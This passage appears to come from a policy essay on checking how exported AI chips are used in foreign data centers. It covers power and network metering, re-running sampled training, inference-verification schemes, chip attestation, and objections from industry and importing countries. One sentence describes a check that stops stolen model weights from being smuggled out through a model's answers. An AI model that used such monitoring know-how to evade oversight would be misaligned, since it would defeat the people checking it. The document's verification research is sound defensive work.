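Network traffic gives a similar clue. If several copies of a model with 100 billion weights train in parallel, at two bytes per number, each copy produces about 200 gigabytes of adjustments at each step, which the system has to combine. A server that writes 10,000 words a second for users sends out well under a megabyte per second. A counter on the links between servers could record the volume and timing of traffic without reading its contents.

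For this method, someone the inspecting government trusts has to put the meters on the right cables, seal them, and return to check that the seals are intact. Between checks, the meters can send out readings continuously, and a visit adds little.

Whole-building power meters are too coarse for the November threshold. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers that cross the threshold need roughly 1 megawatt. In a 100-megawatt building, the regulated activity could account for 1 percent of electricity use. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says BIS's 2025 guidance singled out data centers above 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to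 disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could expose a site that uses far more or far less power than its declared chips need, but they wouldn't show who was renting the chips.

Even a meter on every rack would not show what the computer was used for. A weather simulation spread over many servers alternates between calculating and exchanging results, as AI training does. A company training a translation model and one training a model for an army would probably produce much the same readings. Metering would also expose little confidential information, because the readings would show when large jobs ran and how big they were, but not what they contained.

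### Re-running part of the work

An inspector can check what a training run was by repeating part of it. Training starts with a model whose weights are more or less random. At each step the computer processes a batch of data and adjusts the weights slightly. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash. Given one checkpoint, the training program and the data that was used next, anyone with suitable chips can redo that part of the training and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

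Yonadav Shavit built an inspection scheme on this in 2023, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind). It works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights, and even a tiny change in them would produce a different one.
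2. The developer keeps a transcript of each large training run, with its checkpoints, data and program.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints on them match a declared run.
4. They re-run randomly chosen stretches of the declared run to confirm that the transcript is genuine.

The fingerprints link a file to a piece of hardware, which none of the 1990s safeguards did. Using them would require chips that make and protect the fingerprints, and inspectors who can access the chips or receive signed reports from them.

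Re-running a sample takes much less computing than re-running everything. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 stretches and 100 of them are false. Re-running 30 stretches at random would expose at least one false one about 96 percent of the time, using 3 percent of the original computing. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, that 3 percent would still take 1,000 H100s about nine days at 40 percent of their peak speed. The inspectors need a computer of that size that both sides trust.

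Repeating the same stretch of training rarely gives identical weights, even when nobody cheats, because different chips round and add numbers in slightly different ways. The verifier must either tolerate small differences or prevent them. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, 2024) describes a way to prevent them. It reports reproducing training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. This is encouraging for the principle but offers little guidance on the engineering needed for a model with 100 billion weights, which is about 850 times the size of the language model and trains across many servers at once.

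In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud showed that models briefly fit recent training examples better than others. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint is consistent with the data the developer claims to have just used.

The best recent results are for inference. If an operator declares that its chips answer questions with a particular model, a verifier can store a little evidence with each answer and later repeat some of the calculations. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Jack Min Ong and colleagues needed only 258 bytes of evidence for every 32 tokens (pieces of words) of output, and in tests they detected every substitution of the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Roy Rinberg and colleagues designed a check to stop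 thieves from hiding stolen weights in a model's answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the information a thief could send to below 0.5 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent.

All of this confirms only declared work. To rule out undeclared work, the inspector must also account for the rest of the chips' time, which again requires the logs and the meters. A verified transcript does not establish the purpose either, because the same general model can draft advertisements or help plan an attack.

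Re-running also puts more confidential information at risk than any other method here, because the inspector's computer has to hold the weights, program and data, which may be the most valuable things the company owns. One solution is to do the work on the developer's premises, on a machine that both sides have examined, and let the inspector take away only a pass or a fail. The inspector then has to be there to make sure that the machine is what it seems and to erase it afterwards.

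### Evidence from inside the chip

Attestation can prove a chip's identity and also cover its state, for example with a signed fingerprint of its internal software and security settings. A verifier who knows the expected fingerprint can then confirm that the chip is running an approved version of that software.

Recent Nvidia chips combine this with confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data encrypted everywhere outside a protected part of the hardware. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that this mode slowed most typical language-model queries on H100s by less than 7 percent, which is evidently small enough for ordinary use. But the mode also hides customers' data from the data center's operator, who may then know less about the work than before. A regulator would need an approved monitoring program inside the protected part, and customers would have to accept it.

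Metering would go further by having the chip count its own operations and sign the total. The inspector could compare the signed total with the jobs in the log and no longer depend on the operator for both figures. In 2025, James Petrie and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would put a separate processor beside the accelerator to monitor its use and enclose the two in a tamper-resistant casing. Both sides could audit the design.

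A signed count doesn't show who used an account or why they ran a calculation. It would disclose very little, perhaps one number per chip per day, which makes it attractive where confidentiality is the main obstacle. Visits would matter mostly at the beginning, to check the casing and record the chips' keys, and then occasionally to confirm the casing is intact.

These designs are far from ready for routine inspections. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI through several largely independent methods, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. The methods included whistleblowers and interviews with staff, who may know things that instruments cannot measure, as somebody at the company or the user's ministry usually did in the 1990s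 cases.

### What chipmakers, operators and importing countries object to

Chipmakers worry that customers won't buy hardware that reports on them. Nvidia tried to address this fear in 2025 by saying that its GPUs contained no kill switches or backdoors. A counter that signs a total is much less intrusive than a switch that can disable the chip, and a chip can have one without the other. An open design would help a buyer confirm that a chip has no such switch, although few buyers have the equipment to check that the chip they receive matches the design. External meters avoid this problem because they don't change the chip.

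Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live, which cites CNBC. To enforce this limit, Nvidia needs reliable figures on those rentals, so it has some of the same verification problem as the government.

Operators object that the government is making them do its job. "Data centers are not the police," Morgan Lewis writes, and many of their judgments about customers will be wrong. It adds that some Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that the parties promise only to share the accurate information each needs to obey its own laws, though it admits this makes the contract less certain.

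The objection has merit, since the operator loses business over a false alarm and the seller may have to explain a miss to BIS. But nobody else has the account list. It would be reasonable to ask operators to collect facts, such as ownership documents and chip allocations, and leave difficult judgments to officials. A licensing system that relies on operators' judgment repeats the 1996 arrangement, in which exporters decided whether a customer was civilian.

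Critics also doubt that BIS could use the information. Gear Live notes that the Government Accountability Office has found the bureau stretched by physical exports alone, and that monitoring who logs in to foreign data centers is a far larger task. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar thinks would not fully close the gap. Automated totals and private auditors would reduce the work, but somebody would still have to follow up on discrepancies, and BIS has left some of its existing checks open for more than a year.

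Importing countries are concerned partly about sovereignty and partly about business. Charles Mok, in an article for The Diplomat summarised by Gear Live, warns that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries away from American providers and towards Chinese ones. If so, the United States would lose even the evidence it has now, much as it had no right to inspect India's Param. Supporters of the rule can reply that the threshold exempts small customers and that the 12 million limit applies only to covered companies. That reply is weaker for a Malaysian firm whose ownership is hard to document.

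Joint checks are one way to respect sovereignty. Singapore's officers took part in the visits to Megaspeed, and both Singapore and Malaysia have said they are investigating whether companies forwarded servers or chips that had passed through Malaysia. A local authority could hold the logs and read the meters, then share only discrepancies with Washington. This arrangement depends on trust, but the November rule relies partly on pressure, since BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

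### Which claims need someone on site

For AI chips, the four claims that a visit might support draw on different evidence, and the value of being there varies a great deal:

| Claim | Main evidence | Where a visit is essential | Where a visit adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the chip that the exporter shipped, and it is here | Manufacturer's list of serial numbers; the chip's own signature; timed replies | Examining sampled chips, especially boxed or switched-off ones | Repeatedly locating chips that already answer remotely |
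| It is configured as declared | Laboratory test before export; signed report of the chip's model and internal software | Counting chips, tracing the connections between servers, checking seals | Measuring the speed of a chip whose model is certain |
| These people use it | Customer files; account lists; scheduler logs; invoices | Matching log entries to racks, and live accounts to customer files | Finding out who owns a customer, or whom that customer works for |
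| They use it for this purpose | Re-run samples of training or inference; power and network readings; signed operation counts | Installing and sealing meters; examining the computer that does the re-run | Watching the machines run; learning what happens to a model after training |
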